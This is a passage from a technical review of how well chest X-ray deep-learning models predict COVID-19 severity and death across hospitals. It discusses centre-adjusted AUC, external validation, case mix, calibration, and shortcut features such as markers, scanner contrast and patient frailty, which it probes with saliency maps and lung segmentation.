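For the model that uses only the hospital, the pooled AUC is 0.235 × 0.50 + 0.765 × 0.63 = 0.60. The pooled AUC depends only weakly on how well a model ranks patients from the same hospital. If a model's AUC for same-hospital pairs fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and nothing else changed, its pooled AUC would drop by only about 0.02.

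Yet a doctor who has one monitored bed left is choosing among patients in the same building. For this reason, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that a model meant to guide decisions within a hospital should be judged on pairs from the same hospital. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, use a summary called the centre-adjusted AUC:

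centre-adjusted AUC = Σ w_c × AUC_c

Here AUC_c is the AUC among hospital c's patients, and the weight w_c is that hospital's share of all patients who had the outcome. In the Italian data the weights would be about 0.40 for F, 0.19 for A, 0.14 for D, 0.11 for E, 0.10 for B and 0.05 for C. A model that predicted from the hospital alone would have an AUC of 0.5 within each hospital, so its centre-adjusted AUC would also be 0.5, however much outcome rates differed between hospitals.

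A model with a good average across hospitals can still fail at one of them. Meisner and colleagues give the example of one model that averages 0.70 and ranges from 0.55 to 0.85 across hospitals, and another that averages 0.68 and ranges from 0.64 to 0.72. Someone planning to use a model at a new hospital might well prefer the second.

AUC estimates from small hospitals are imprecise. Hospital C, for example, has 23 severe patients and 8 mild ones. If a model's AUC there were 0.75, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.57 to 0.93, using a standard approximation. With the same AUC at hospital F, the interval would be about 0.70 to 0.80.

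The choice of weights also matters. The 2014 study predicted death after traumatic brain injury from clinical data, without images, in 2,081 patients at 35 European hospitals. It used the c-index, a measure similar to the AUC that takes account of when patients die. The overall value was 0.80, but the middle half of the hospitals ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, and the average ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how the researchers weighted the hospitals. Their preferred method gave an average of 0.77, with a predicted range of 0.60 to 0.95 for another hospital. The individual hospitals' results are therefore worth publishing along with any average. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline for data of this kind, recommends reporting performance across hospitals.

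Soda and colleagues measured accuracy, sensitivity and specificity but not the AUC, so it is unknown how well their networks rank patients within a single hospital. The best available evidence is the networks' accuracy when a whole hospital was left out of training.

### Three ways of using the X-ray

The team built three kinds of model, each of which received a different amount of the image.

The "handcrafted" model used only the lung area of each X-ray, which a network outlined and radiologists corrected. A program moved a window of 21 × 21 pixels across the lungs and calculated 42 measures of brightness and texture at each position. It then reduced each measure to seven summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, which gave 294 numbers per patient. A conventional classifier selected the useful numbers and made the prediction.

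The "hybrid" model used the rectangular area of the X-ray around the lungs, which also includes the heart, the spine and any tubes that cross the chest. A convolutional network processed this area, and a conventional classifier made the prediction from the network's output.

The "end-to-end" model, a standard convolutional network called ResNet-50, took the whole image and made the prediction itself. Both kinds of network were trained first on everyday photographs, then on 5,863 chest X-rays of people with and without pneumonia, and finally on the COVID-19 patients.

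The researchers tested each model in two ways. In ten-fold validation, they divided the patients into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. This is internal validation, since patients from the same hospital could be in both the training and test data. In leave-one-centre-out validation, they trained on five hospitals and tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each hospital. The table shows the accuracy of the best version of each model.

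| Input | Model | Ten-fold | Leave-one-centre-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Handcrafted | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Image only | Hybrid | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Image only | End-to-end | 74.2% | 70.5% |
| Clinical data only | Conventional classifier | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| Image and clinical data | Handcrafted | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Image and clinical data | Hybrid | 76.9% | 74.3% |
| Image and clinical data | End-to-end | 74.8% | 70.9% |

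In ten-fold validation, the end-to-end network was right 74.2% of the time using the image alone. That is about 17 percentage points better than a model given only the hospital and 13 points better than one given only whether the patient was supine. Neither hospital nor position alone can account for the network's accuracy, and the two together probably cannot either.

A grade of lung damage alone comes much closer to matching the best network. A radiologist with more than ten years' experience graded the damage in 240 randomly chosen X-rays, and a classifier that used only this grade was right for 71.8% of those patients. With 240 patients, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way, and the radiologist could also see the patient's posture and any tubes, which may have influenced the grade. Even so, the grade predicted the outcome almost as well as the best network, which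 is the study's best evidence that the networks rely on signs of lung disease.

Accuracy rose across the three image-only models as they received more of the picture outside the lungs, but that may not explain the rise, because the models also differ in other ways. The handcrafted statistics are averages and similar summaries over both lungs, so they lose the location of an opacity, which a convolutional network can use. The hybrid and end-to-end networks are more alike, and they differed by only 1.4 points. The paper is inconsistent about whether that difference was statistically significant.

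The networks' results may also depend heavily on how researchers prepare the images. Olar and colleagues trained an image-only network on 1,103 patients from the enlarged Italian dataset. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.596 in cross-validation and 0.625 on 486 further patients. Predicting from posture alone would give 0.595 in the original data. Olar and colleagues had first moved the lungs in every image to a standard position and evened out the contrast, which may have removed clues that the earlier networks used. But they also defined a severe outcome differently, as mechanical ventilation or death, and their test result was very uncertain, so we can't tell from this comparison why their network did so much worse.

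### What the drop at unseen hospitals means

All three image-only models scored between three and four points lower when the training data did not include the test hospital. The end-to-end network's drop of 3.7 points corresponds to about 30 of the 820 patients.

A model that had learned only the training hospitals' outcome rates would have no useful information about patients at a new hospital. It would predict "severe" for all of them, because severe outcomes were slightly more common in every combination of five hospitals. That prediction would be correct for 53.2% of all patients, or 55.4% if each hospital counted equally. The end-to-end network reached 70.5%, so most of what it had learned carried over to new hospitals. Recognising the hospital could explain part of the 3.7 points it lost, but so could several other causes.

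The clearest sign of this is that models that used no images also lost accuracy. The best model based on clinical data fell from 75.7% to 73.4%. With only three clinical variables (age, blood oxygen and lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases), accuracy fell from 74% to 70%, about as much as for the end-to-end network. Laterality markers on X-rays can't explain these drops, so the relation between the clinical measurements and the outcome must have differed between hospitals, because of the patients they admitted or the treatment they gave.

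Clinical data also have some site effects. Which values were missing depended largely on each hospital's procedures, and the team filled every gap with the average for that variable. A patient whose value is exactly the average therefore probably came from a hospital that did not do the test. D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, was missing for 77.6% of patients, yet two of the three kinds of classifier selected it every time. Soda and colleagues attribute this to the strong difference in D-dimer between severe and mild patients, but the pattern of missing values could also have contributed. Missing values are less likely to explain the result with three variables, since age was never missing and the other two were missing for 16.5% and 24.6% of patients.

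The size of the training set also changed. Each model trained on about 738 patients in ten-fold validation, but on only 495 when hospital F was the test hospital. Networks trained on so few patients tend to perform worse when the number falls further.

Some of the loss may come from the threshold rather than from a poorer ranking of patients. At unseen hospitals, the hybrid network classified more patients as severe: its sensitivity rose from 76.9% to 80.6%, while its specificity fell from 68.0% to 54.9%. Both figures varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 and 21 points. Scores that were systematically too high at some hospitals and too low at others would produce this kind of variation. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict cardiovascular disease, explains that standard methods that ignore differences between centres give poorly calibrated predictions,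 and that calibration worsens as those differences grow. At hospital A, 71% of patients had severe outcomes, compared with 50% at the other five. A model trained on those five could rank hospital A's patients well and still classify too many of them as mild.

Finally, the two columns of the table are not strictly comparable. In leave-one-centre-out validation, the handcrafted model had an accuracy of 62.5%, a sensitivity of 64.1% and a specificity of 64.4%. Accuracy on a single group of patients always lies between sensitivity and specificity, but here it is lower than both, so these figures must be averages over hospitals. If the team gave each hospital equal weight, the 31 patients at hospital C counted as much as the 325 at hospital F.

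The best accuracy with both images and clinical data fell from 76.9% to 75.2%, but the first figure comes from the hybrid model and the second from the handcrafted one. The handcrafted model's accuracy with both kinds of data hardly changed, going from 75.5% to 75.2%. Its image measurements came only from inside the lungs, so this stability would fit the idea that information from outside the lungs transfers less well. But the handcrafted model lost 3.3 points with images alone, which does not fit that idea. Later work on the same patients, such as *Multi-objective optimization determines when, which and how to fuse deep networks* (2022), looked for better ways to combine the two kinds of data.

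### Accuracy on AP and PA images

Soda and colleagues also compared accuracy on AP and PA images. In most cases the models did better on AP images, though not much better than their overall averages. The researchers think this is because the models had far more AP images to learn from. They find the result encouraging because AP images are usually of poorer quality and harder to interpret.

Their explanation is plausible, particularly for leave-one-centre-out validation. The published percentages imply that about 131 patients had PA images, 85 of them at hospital D. When hospital D was held out for testing, PA images made up only about 7% of the training data. But because most patients with PA images were at hospital D, comparing AP with PA largely means comparing the other hospitals with D, so anything unusual about D's patients or machines could also have lowered accuracy on PA images.

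The result is also relevant to whether the models relied on posture, a clue that leaving out a hospital does not remove. By the shares given earlier, a model that called every supine patient severe and everyone else mild would be right less often for supine patients (59%) than for the others (68%). The actual models mostly did better on AP images, where the projection is the same for everyone and cannot separate severe from mild cases. Most of their accuracy must have come from something else in those images. That could be lung damage, but also age, heart size or whether the patient could sit up.

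The effect of equipment is harder to assess. The hospitals used both analogue and digital machines, and the images differed in size, resolution and number of grey levels. Many also showed pacemakers, catheters and other metal objects. Soda and colleagues suggest that this variety made the task harder and may be why the images predicted outcomes less well than the clinical data. But pacemakers and catheters may have made the task easier for some patients, since they are also signs of illness. The study did not test the models on images with these objects removed.

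The end-to-end network's positive predictive value is 76% in this dataset, but it would probably be lower in a real emergency department because the study's enrolment was balanced. It would be 42% if only 20% of patients had severe outcomes and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Soda and colleagues note that a model's output can be adjusted to a different outcome rate without retraining the model.

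## Does accuracy hold at hospitals the model has not seen?

In the Italian study, image-only models were three to four percentage points less accurate when the researchers tested them on a hospital left out of training. But all six hospitals were in one country, treated their patients in the same few months and contributed to the same research project, so this was an easier test than using a finished model in another country.

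### From Madrid to Hoboken and Seoul

Wu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues (2022), in *Developing and Validating Multi-Modal Models for Mortality Prediction in COVID-19 Patients*, trained models to predict death within 30 days of admission, using data from 1,628 patients in a network of 17 hospitals in Madrid. The test patients came from a community hospital in Hoboken, New Jersey, and a university hospital in Seoul. Two Hoboken physicians and a data scientist, none of whom had helped tune the models, ran the tests. This precaution matters because a team that repeatedly checks its model against the test data can end up fitting the model to that data.

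The team built three models. The X-ray model, a DenseNet-121 network, used only the first X-ray. Its developers had pretrained it on more than 200,000 American X-rays to recognise 14 findings. The records model used age, other illnesses and blood tests from the first 24 hours, but no image. The combined model used the records plus the X-ray model's predicted probability.

| | Madrid | Hoboken | Seoul |
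|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,628 | 201 | 315 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 189 (11.6%) | 87 (43.3%) | 5 (1.6%) |
| Mean age of survivors | 65.7 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Mean age of those who died | 79.6 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| AUC, X-ray model (95% interval) | 0.81 (0.78–0.83) | 0.72 (0.66–0.78) | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) |
| AUC, records model (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.79–0.84) | 0.74 (0.68–0.80) | 0.92 (0.88–0.96) |
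| AUC, combined model (95% interval) | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.76 (0.70–0.82) | 0.95 (0.92–0.98) |

The Madrid figures come from internal validation and are probably a little too high. The team tried more than 300 combinations of settings for the X-ray model and chose among them using the same patients it then used to measure the AUC.

The X-ray model's AUC was 0.09 lower in Hoboken than in Madrid, and the records model's was 0.08 lower. In Seoul, both models scored higher than in Madrid, by 0.09 and 0.10. The simplest explanation is that both models were affected by differences in the patients or their outcomes rather than in the images. The X-ray model might have learned something about Madrid's machines or markers that was useless in Hoboken, but such a shortcut would not explain the drop in the records model, which uses only ages, diagnoses and blood tests.

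### How case mix can lower an AUC

Case mix can change a model's AUC from one hospital to another even if its predictions are equally accurate for similar patients at both. Suppose a model sorts patients into three grades, and at every hospital 5% of mild patients die, 20% of moderate patients and 50% of severe patients. A hospital with 100 patients in each grade has 75 deaths and 225 survivors, and the model's AUC there is 0.77. Another hospital is so full that it admits only moderate and severe patients, again 100 of each. Its death rate is 35% instead of 25%, and the AUC is only 0.66 because the mild patients, who were the easiest to tell apart from those who died, are missing.

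Something similar may have happened in Hoboken, where the death rate was much higher than in Madrid and the patients who died were more like the survivors. They were only 7 years older on average, compared with 14 years in Madrid and 18 in Seoul. Wu and colleagues don't calculate how much this would matter, but a rough estimate is possible. For a model that used nothing but age, if ages in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years,

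AUC = Φ(difference in mean age / (15 × √2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives 0.74 in Madrid, 0.63 in Hoboken and 0.81 in Seoul. The 15 years is an assumption, but the three hospitals come out in the same order as in the actual results, and the fall from Madrid to Hoboken is of similar size.

The link between patients' other illnesses and death also differed between Madrid and Hoboken. In Madrid, heart disease caused by narrowed arteries, stroke, chronic kidney disease and cancer were each more than twice as common among those who died as among survivors. In Hoboken, only kidney disease clearly differed between the two groups. Diabetes was slightly more common among survivors there (39.4% against 35.6%), and hypertension was equally common.

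Besides case mix, hospital strain and short follow-up could have affected both models. Hoboken is in the New York metropolitan area, and its patients were admitted during the surge of March and April 2020. If some of them died because staff or equipment ran short, neither an X-ray nor a blood test on admission could have predicted it. The hospital's data also date from 21 April, only ten days after the last admissions they cover, so some patients whom the study counted as survivors may have died later within the 30 days. Such wrong labels usually lower the AUC of any model that predicts better than chance.

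### How far the comparison can be trusted

The records model is an imperfect control because records have site effects too. Only about 6% of Madrid's survivors had hypertension on record, compared with 54% of Hoboken's, although the Madrid patients were older. This difference seems to reflect record-keeping more than health. Hoboken and Seoul also lacked some variables that Madrid had recorded, and the team filled the gaps with zeros. The records model could therefore have lost accuracy in Hoboken because of these data problems, while the X-ray model lost a similar amount because of shortcuts. The similarity would then be a coincidence, but the study can't rule that out.

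Each Hoboken AUC also has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the X-ray model could have lost a few points more than the records model without the study detecting it. The results are therefore evidence against image artefacts as the main cause of the fall, but artefacts could still be a minor cause.

These results are weak evidence of whether the X-ray model detected lung damage or frailty. A network that estimated age from the heart and bones would also have performed worse in Hoboken, where age separated the groups less well.

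The Seoul results are very weak evidence because only five patients died there, so each death accounts for a fifth of the AUC. If the X-ray model had ranked one of the five in the middle of the survivors instead of at the top, its AUC would have dropped by 0.10. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the AUC of 0.90 should be about 0.72 to 1, rather than the published 0.86 to 0.94.

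There may also be a mistake in the Seoul figures. The published accuracy of each model is identical to its AUC, down to the limits of the interval. Accuracy can be checked against sensitivity and specificity, which for the X-ray model were 0.63 and 0.86. With 5 deaths and 310 survivors, they imply

accuracy = (0.63 × 5 + 0.86 × 310) / 315 = 0.86

rather than the published 0.90. The same check gives 0.88 instead of 0.92 for the records model. Someone probably copied one row of the table into the other. The accuracy row is the obvious suspect, since it doesn't fit the other figures, but the intervals are about as wide as one would expect for an accuracy measured on 315 patients. It is therefore not certain that the AUCs are right either. The description of the patients is puzzling too. According to the paper, they were in intensive care, yet the survivors' mean age was 46 and fewer than 2%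 of the patients died.

### Why the paper reports the opposite trend

Wu and colleagues tuned their models for a different measure, the F1-score, and it led them to a different impression of Hoboken. The F1-score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The X-ray model's F1-score was 0.37 in Madrid, 0.64 in Hoboken and 0.13 in Seoul. The researchers call the higher scores in Hoboken unexpected and think the high death rate there is the more likely explanation. The other possibility they give is that the network extracted better features from images taken in an American hospital because it had learned its basic features from American X-rays.

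The death rate is enough to explain the rise in F1-score. If the X-ray model had kept its Madrid sensitivity (0.76) and specificity (0.72) everywhere, its F1-score would have been about 0.71 in Hoboken and 0.08 in Seoul. Its actual score in Hoboken was lower, at 0.64. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the death rate in this way, was also lower in Hoboken than in Madrid, so there is no sign that familiar American images helped. They might have prevented a larger fall, but the study did not test this.

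### Masking the background in training

The team took one precaution against shortcuts that few others did. A program drew rectangles around each lung, the trachea (windpipe) and the mediastinum, the middle of the chest that contains the heart and large vessels. Clinicians corrected the rectangles where necessary. The researchers then made four altered copies of each training image:

1. The trachea is black.
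2. Random noise replaces the trachea.
3. The trachea and the background are black.
4. Random noise replaces the trachea and the background.

Each time the program used an image in training, it picked one of the five versions at random. If it picked them equally often, the background was missing 40% of the time and the trachea 80% of the time. A network that relied on a letter in the corner would have made many errors when the background was missing, so training should have pushed it towards features in the lungs and mediastinum. Hiding the trachea also removes part of any breathing tube. The best-scoring version of the model used this masking, which suggests that the network could do well in Madrid without the background.

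But the background was still visible in the other three versions, so the network could have learned to use a marker when one was present. The researchers did not mask any images in testing. If they had tested the finished model on masked and unmasked X-rays of the same patients, any difference in AUC would have measured how much the model used the hidden areas. The rectangles also leave other features visible, including chest electrodes, heart size and the machine's image contrast.

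The team also checked the model with saliency maps made with Grad-CAM, a common method. They averaged the maps of Madrid patients who died and to whom the model had given a probability above 0.6. The bright areas lay over the lungs and mediastinum. This average should have revealed a marker that always appeared in the same corner and strongly affected the predictions, but it would have diluted one whose position varied. It also omits the survivors, the deaths that the model missed and everyone in Hoboken and Seoul, so it cannot explain why accuracy changed at those two sites. A bright mediastinum is also as consistent with the model relying on signs of an old, enlarged heart as on signs of pneumonia.

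### From Pennsylvania to Rhode Island

A larger American test also compared models with and without images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs*, trained prognosis models on patients from four University of Pennsylvania hospitals and tested them on patients from four hospitals affiliated with Brown University in Rhode Island. The paper's patient totals conflict, but its description of the methods gives 2,011 patients from Pennsylvania, with a fifth of them held back for internal validation, and 546 from Rhode Island.

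The method came from *Prognostication of patients with COVID-19 using artificial intelligence*, which Jiao and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. *Deep Learning With Chest Radiographs for Making Prognoses in Patients With COVID-19* reports that X-rays and clinical data together predicted outcomes better than clinical data alone in Jiao and colleagues' external validation. The two papers share several authors and probably many patients, so neither independently confirms the other.

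The image model first outlined the lungs and removed everything else from the X-ray. A network then estimated whether the patient would have a "critical event", the paper's term for severe deterioration. A separate clinical model used 16 variables, such as age, blood oxygen and existing illnesses. The team also built models that predicted how soon the critical event would come, and evaluated those models with the C-index, which accounts for timing.

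| | Internal validation (Pennsylvania) | External validation (Rhode Island) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for a critical event, image | 0.814 | 0.759 | −0.055 |
| AUC for a critical event, clinical data | 0.846 | 0.785 | −0.061 |
| AUC for a critical event, both | 0.860 | 0.799 | −0.061 |
| C-index for timing, image | 0.760 | 0.712 | −0.048 |
| C-index for timing, clinical data | 0.739 | 0.718 | −0.021 |
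| C-index for timing, both | 0.791 | 0.766 | −0.025 |

The results for predicting whether a critical event would happen followed the same pattern as in Hoboken. The clinical model lost slightly more accuracy than the image model, even though image artefacts couldn't have affected it. Markers outside the lungs can't explain the image model's loss, because the team had removed them. The Rhode Island patients, however, were five years older on average than those in the internal test, and their blood oxygen, white blood cell counts and levels of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) differed significantly.

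In predicting when the event would happen, the image model lost more than twice as much accuracy as the clinical model. Differences between the patients could still explain this if they affected how well X-rays predict timing more than how well blood tests do. The larger loss would also be expected if the image model had learned characteristics of Pennsylvania's X-ray machines, since contrast and sharpness remain after everything outside the lungs is removed from the image.

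All of these differences are less certain than the paper's intervals suggest. Kim and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.746 to 0.771 for the image model's external AUC, which is too narrow for 546 patients. If about a quarter of them had critical events, as in the study's patients overall, the standard approximation gives roughly 0.71 to 0.81, so the whole fall in AUC could be due to chance. Chance would also tend to move both models' AUCs in the same direction, because the team tested them on the same patients, and a sample that happens to include many borderline patients is hard for any model.

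The AUC of the same paper's detection model fell further, from 0.925 in internal validation to 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. The AUC of another detection model, in *Multi center validation of an artificial intelligence system*, fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Larger losses would be expected because many detection datasets mix images from different sources, though the external test sets also differed in difficulty.

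### Evening out the contrast of two hospitals

Bae and colleagues pooled 515 COVID-19 patients from hospitals in Stony Brook, New York, and Newark, New Jersey, and used cross-validation. This is internal validation, because they did not train at one hospital and test at the other. The study is still relevant because the two hospitals' images had visibly different ranges of brightness, and the researchers measured the effect of removing that difference.

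They used histogram matching to adjust every X-ray from both hospitals to the average brightness distribution of 80 images from Stony Brook. For example, a pixel brighter than 30% of the pixels in its own image receives the brightness that exceeds 30% of pixels in the average distribution. This keeps the order of pixels from dark to bright within each image, while giving the images from both hospitals the same brightness range.

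| Prognosis model | AUC before matching | AUC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ventilation | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, death | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Texture measures, ventilation | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Texture measures, death | 0.77 | 0.78 |

If the models had been using brightness to recognise the hospital and predict from its outcome rate, matching should have lowered these AUCs. They rose instead, so the brightness difference seems to have acted as noise that obscured useful information. However, the changes are within the margins of error, and the paper doesn't report how many patients died or needed ventilation at each hospital. If the rates were similar, recognising the hospital wouldn't have helped the models predict outcomes. Matching also leaves differences in sharpness and resolution, so a network might still have told the hospitals apart.

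Radiology residents scored the same X-rays for lung damage, and a simple model based on their scores had an AUC of 0.75 for ventilation and 0.79 for death. The networks, which received only the lung region of each X-ray, did no better. Human grading of the lungs had also been enough to match the network's accuracy in Italy.

### What a fall can mean

When a prognosis model does worse at a new hospital, it may have relied on a shortcut, or the new patients may be harder to rank. The outcome may also mean something different there. In Bae and colleagues' data, 60 of the 108 patients in their sixties went on a ventilator and 42 died. Among the 53 patients aged 80 or over, only 13 went on a ventilator, but 29 died. Bae and colleagues note that some patients had standing orders against intubation, which the study did not take into account. If hospitals differ in how they use such orders, their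 outcome labels will differ too.

*Deep Learning With Chest Radiographs for Making Prognoses in Patients With COVID-19*, a Korean study, has the same problem. It counted patients as having acute respiratory distress syndrome if they received high-flow oxygen through the nose, a ventilator or a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. At the Seoul hospital that supplied the training data, 55 patients received high-flow oxygen and 31 a ventilator, so the label mostly stood for the milder treatment. In the external cohort, drawn from 17 centres, 10 patients received high-flow oxygen and 29 a ventilator.

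A hospital could separate these explanations by training a new model on its own patients. If the new model did no better than the imported one, the hospital's patients would be hard to rank by risk. If it did much better, the imported model must have learned something that did not transfer. Wu and colleagues recommend that hospitals adapt models to local data, but they did not try this in Hoboken, where 87 deaths would have been a small number for training a network.

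### What a stable score can hide

A model can also keep its accuracy at a new hospital while relying on a shortcut, if the new hospital has the same shortcut. Suppose two hospitals use the same make of portable X-ray machine, and each uses it for 80% of the COVID-19 patients who die and 40% of those who survive. A network that recognised only the machine would have an AUC of (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70 at both, so external validation at the second hospital would look successful. At a third hospital, where every COVID-19 patient has a portable X-ray, the AUC would be 0.50.

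Hospitals share many of these habits. Most X-ray their weakest patients lying down, and many buy equipment from the same few manufacturers. All the training images in the Korean study were AP, so its network could not have learned to use the projection, but most other teams trained on a mixture of projections. A stable AUC is weaker evidence of what a model has learned when the hospitals are more alike. Four university hospitals in Pennsylvania and four in Rhode Island are therefore a weaker test than Madrid and Hoboken.

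Frailty is the hardest shortcut to detect, because it is linked to death at every hospital. External validation can therefore hardly distinguish a network that relies on signs of pneumonia from one that relies on signs of old age.

### Calibration at a new hospital

A model may rank patients correctly at a new hospital but give badly wrong probabilities. Wu and colleagues do not report calibration, but differences in death rates between sites could make the errors large. If the X-ray model's average predicted risk had stayed at Madrid's 11.6%, it would have predicted about 23 deaths in Hoboken, where 87 patients died, and about 37 in Seoul, where 5 died.

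When only the death rate differs between hospitals, there is a simple correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of death at the new hospital / odds of death at the training hospital)

The odds of death were 189 / 1,439 = 0.13 in Madrid and 87 / 114 = 0.76 in Hoboken, so the correction for Hoboken multiplies every patient's odds by 5.8. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 59% in Hoboken and 3% in Seoul.

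The correction assumes that patients who die are similar from one hospital to the next, and that survivors are too. But the table shows that Seoul's survivors were 20 years younger than Madrid's. A model that responds to age would already have given Seoul's survivors lower risks, and the formula would then lower those risks too far. In practice, a hospital has to compare the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes before it can correct the predictions.

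The Korean team did measure calibration, using a statistical test in which a small P value means that the predicted probabilities do not fit the outcomes. In the external cohort, its image model failed this test for predicting a hospital stay of two weeks or less and the need for oxygen (both P < 0.001). Differences in how common these outcomes were explain much of the poor fit. At the training hospital, 61% of patients went home within two weeks, compared with 24% in the external cohort, and 22% needed oxygen, compared with 13%.

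The image model narrowly passed the external test for acute respiratory distress syndrome (P = 0.08). The results were reversed at its own hospital, where it passed for length of stay and oxygen but failed for the syndrome (P = 0.002), although that internal test included only 75 patients. Passing means only that the test detected no clear error, and it could easily have missed one because there were few cases of the syndrome.

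### Change over time

The patients in these studies fell ill in the first year of the pandemic, and COVID-19 has changed since then. The Korean team notes that vaccination makes severe illness less common, which would lower the positive predictive value of its model. Most of its patients also fell ill before trials had reported on the steroid dexamethasone and antiviral drugs, so a model trained on these patients would probably overestimate the risk for people who receive those treatments.

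New treatments could also affect the ranking. If a drug mainly helps patients with extensive pneumonia, opacity on an X-ray becomes a weaker sign of who will die, and even a model that measures opacity perfectly will have a lower AUC. A model that relied on age might lose less accuracy. The fall in accuracy would then suggest that the model had based its predictions on the lungs.

Tests on later patients are scarce. Kim and colleagues ran their system live on 820 X-rays at Rhode Island Hospital in October and November 2020. Only 80 of the X-rays came with a COVID-19 test from within 24 hours, and only 3 of those tests were positive, far too few to test the prognosis models. The reported accuracy of 95% is for detection and corresponds to 76 correct answers out of 80. Calling every patient negative would have given 77 correct answers.

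More recent studies address related questions. *AI derived CT biomarker score for robust COVID 19 mortality* (2025) presents a score that uses CT scans, clinical data and blood tests to predict death in hospital. Its performance was consistent in training but varied in external validation. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) tested a detection model on patients from a Kuwaiti hospital whose data they had not used for training or tuning. *Mortality Prediction from Patient's First Day PAAC Radiograph* uses chest X-rays to predict death in intensive care patients without COVID-19.

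Training a model at many hospitals might help it stay accurate at new ones. *A New Privacy-First AI Predicts COVID Severity Using X-Rays and Medical Records* describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutions around the world trained together to predict how much oxygen patients would need. They used federated learning, in which each institution trains the model on its own patients and shares the updated weights instead of the data. With many institutions involved, a marker or machine found at only one would be less useful for predicting outcomes, unless outcomes there were unusual. But EXAM used vital signs and blood tests along with the X-ray, so we can't tell from its overall accuracy whether the image part of the model transfers any better.

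## Which parts of the image drive the prediction?

To find out which image feature misled a model that lost accuracy at a new hospital, researchers have to examine or alter the images. They can map the regions that influence the model, remove everything outside the lungs, cover the lungs, compare results across types of image, or train a second model to detect a suspected artefact. Researchers working on COVID-19 detection have used all of these methods, but prognosis researchers have relied mostly on the two weakest, mapping and removing the background.

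### Saliency maps

Grad-CAM, the usual method of making saliency maps, works on the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids. Each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears. The program calculates how much the output would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

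map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is a grid and wₖ is its weight. DenseNet-121, which several prognosis teams used, reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to grids of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, but its value also depends on pixels well outside that square. A bright patch on the map therefore shows roughly where the network responded, without identifying the feature that caused the response.

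Maps can still reveal an obvious shortcut. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) trained detection networks to sort 2,678 X-rays from eight sources into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. Published maps are often a few handpicked examples, so the team combined the maps of all the test images. They also used LIME, a method that divides an image into patches and finds those that raise the probability of the predicted category. Networks that received whole images often responded to the upper corners, where hospitals print labels. Two of the three networks hardly responded to the lungs when they identified normal lungs or other pneumonia.

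A map centred on the lungs is much less informative. Dack and Dai trained networks to identify which collection an X-ray came from, a task that doesn't require detecting disease. Yet when the images were cropped to the lungs, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted mainly the lungs. Anyone who saw those maps without knowing the task could easily have concluded that the networks were detecting pneumonia.

Further tests suggest that these networks relied on brightness and texture. When the researchers cut the cropped images into patches and shuffled the patches, which destroys the anatomy, a network still identified the collection with an F1-score of 0.98, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Shuffling every pixel, which leaves little except the overall distribution of brightness, reduced the score to 0.63. When the cropped images were instead shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the score was 0.94.

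An X-ray machine leaves traces in an image's contrast and sharpness. These traces affect every pixel, so cropping does not remove them. Zhang and colleagues (2023), who studied COVID-19 detection, call them "intrinsic" shortcuts. These shortcuts are hard to remove because pneumonia also changes the image's contrast.

*Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) cites earlier work in which models with convincing maps did not always do well on new data, and some models that did well had unconvincing maps.

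For prognosis, the Madrid team's average Grad-CAM map highlighted the lungs and the middle of the chest, but the same objection applies. *Deep learning approach for early prediction of COVID-19 mortality using chest X-ray* reports a clear difference between the maps of its two outcome groups, although lung lesions were common in both. This is weak evidence that the network relied on the lungs, because a network that separated the groups by some other feature could also produce different maps.

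### Keeping only the lungs

In segmentation, a program outlines the lungs and blacks out everything else, so a network trained on segmented images cannot use a letter in the corner. Teixeira and colleagues measured how segmentation affects detection by training the same kinds of network on whole and segmented images. The table gives F1-scores, including the best network's results for the two diagnoses.

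| Task | Whole image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Detecting other pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Naming the image's source | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Restricting the images to the segmented lungs reduced performance most for COVID-19 detection. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the networks had relied on labels such as "AP Portable", which mark patients too ill to stand. But segmentation also removes the heart and any disease outside the lung outline, so some of the drop may come from losing legitimate information.

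Even after segmentation, networks recognised images from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) with an F1-score of 0.91. Most of the normal images came from the RSNA collection, so a network could still do well by treating RSNA images as free of COVID-19.

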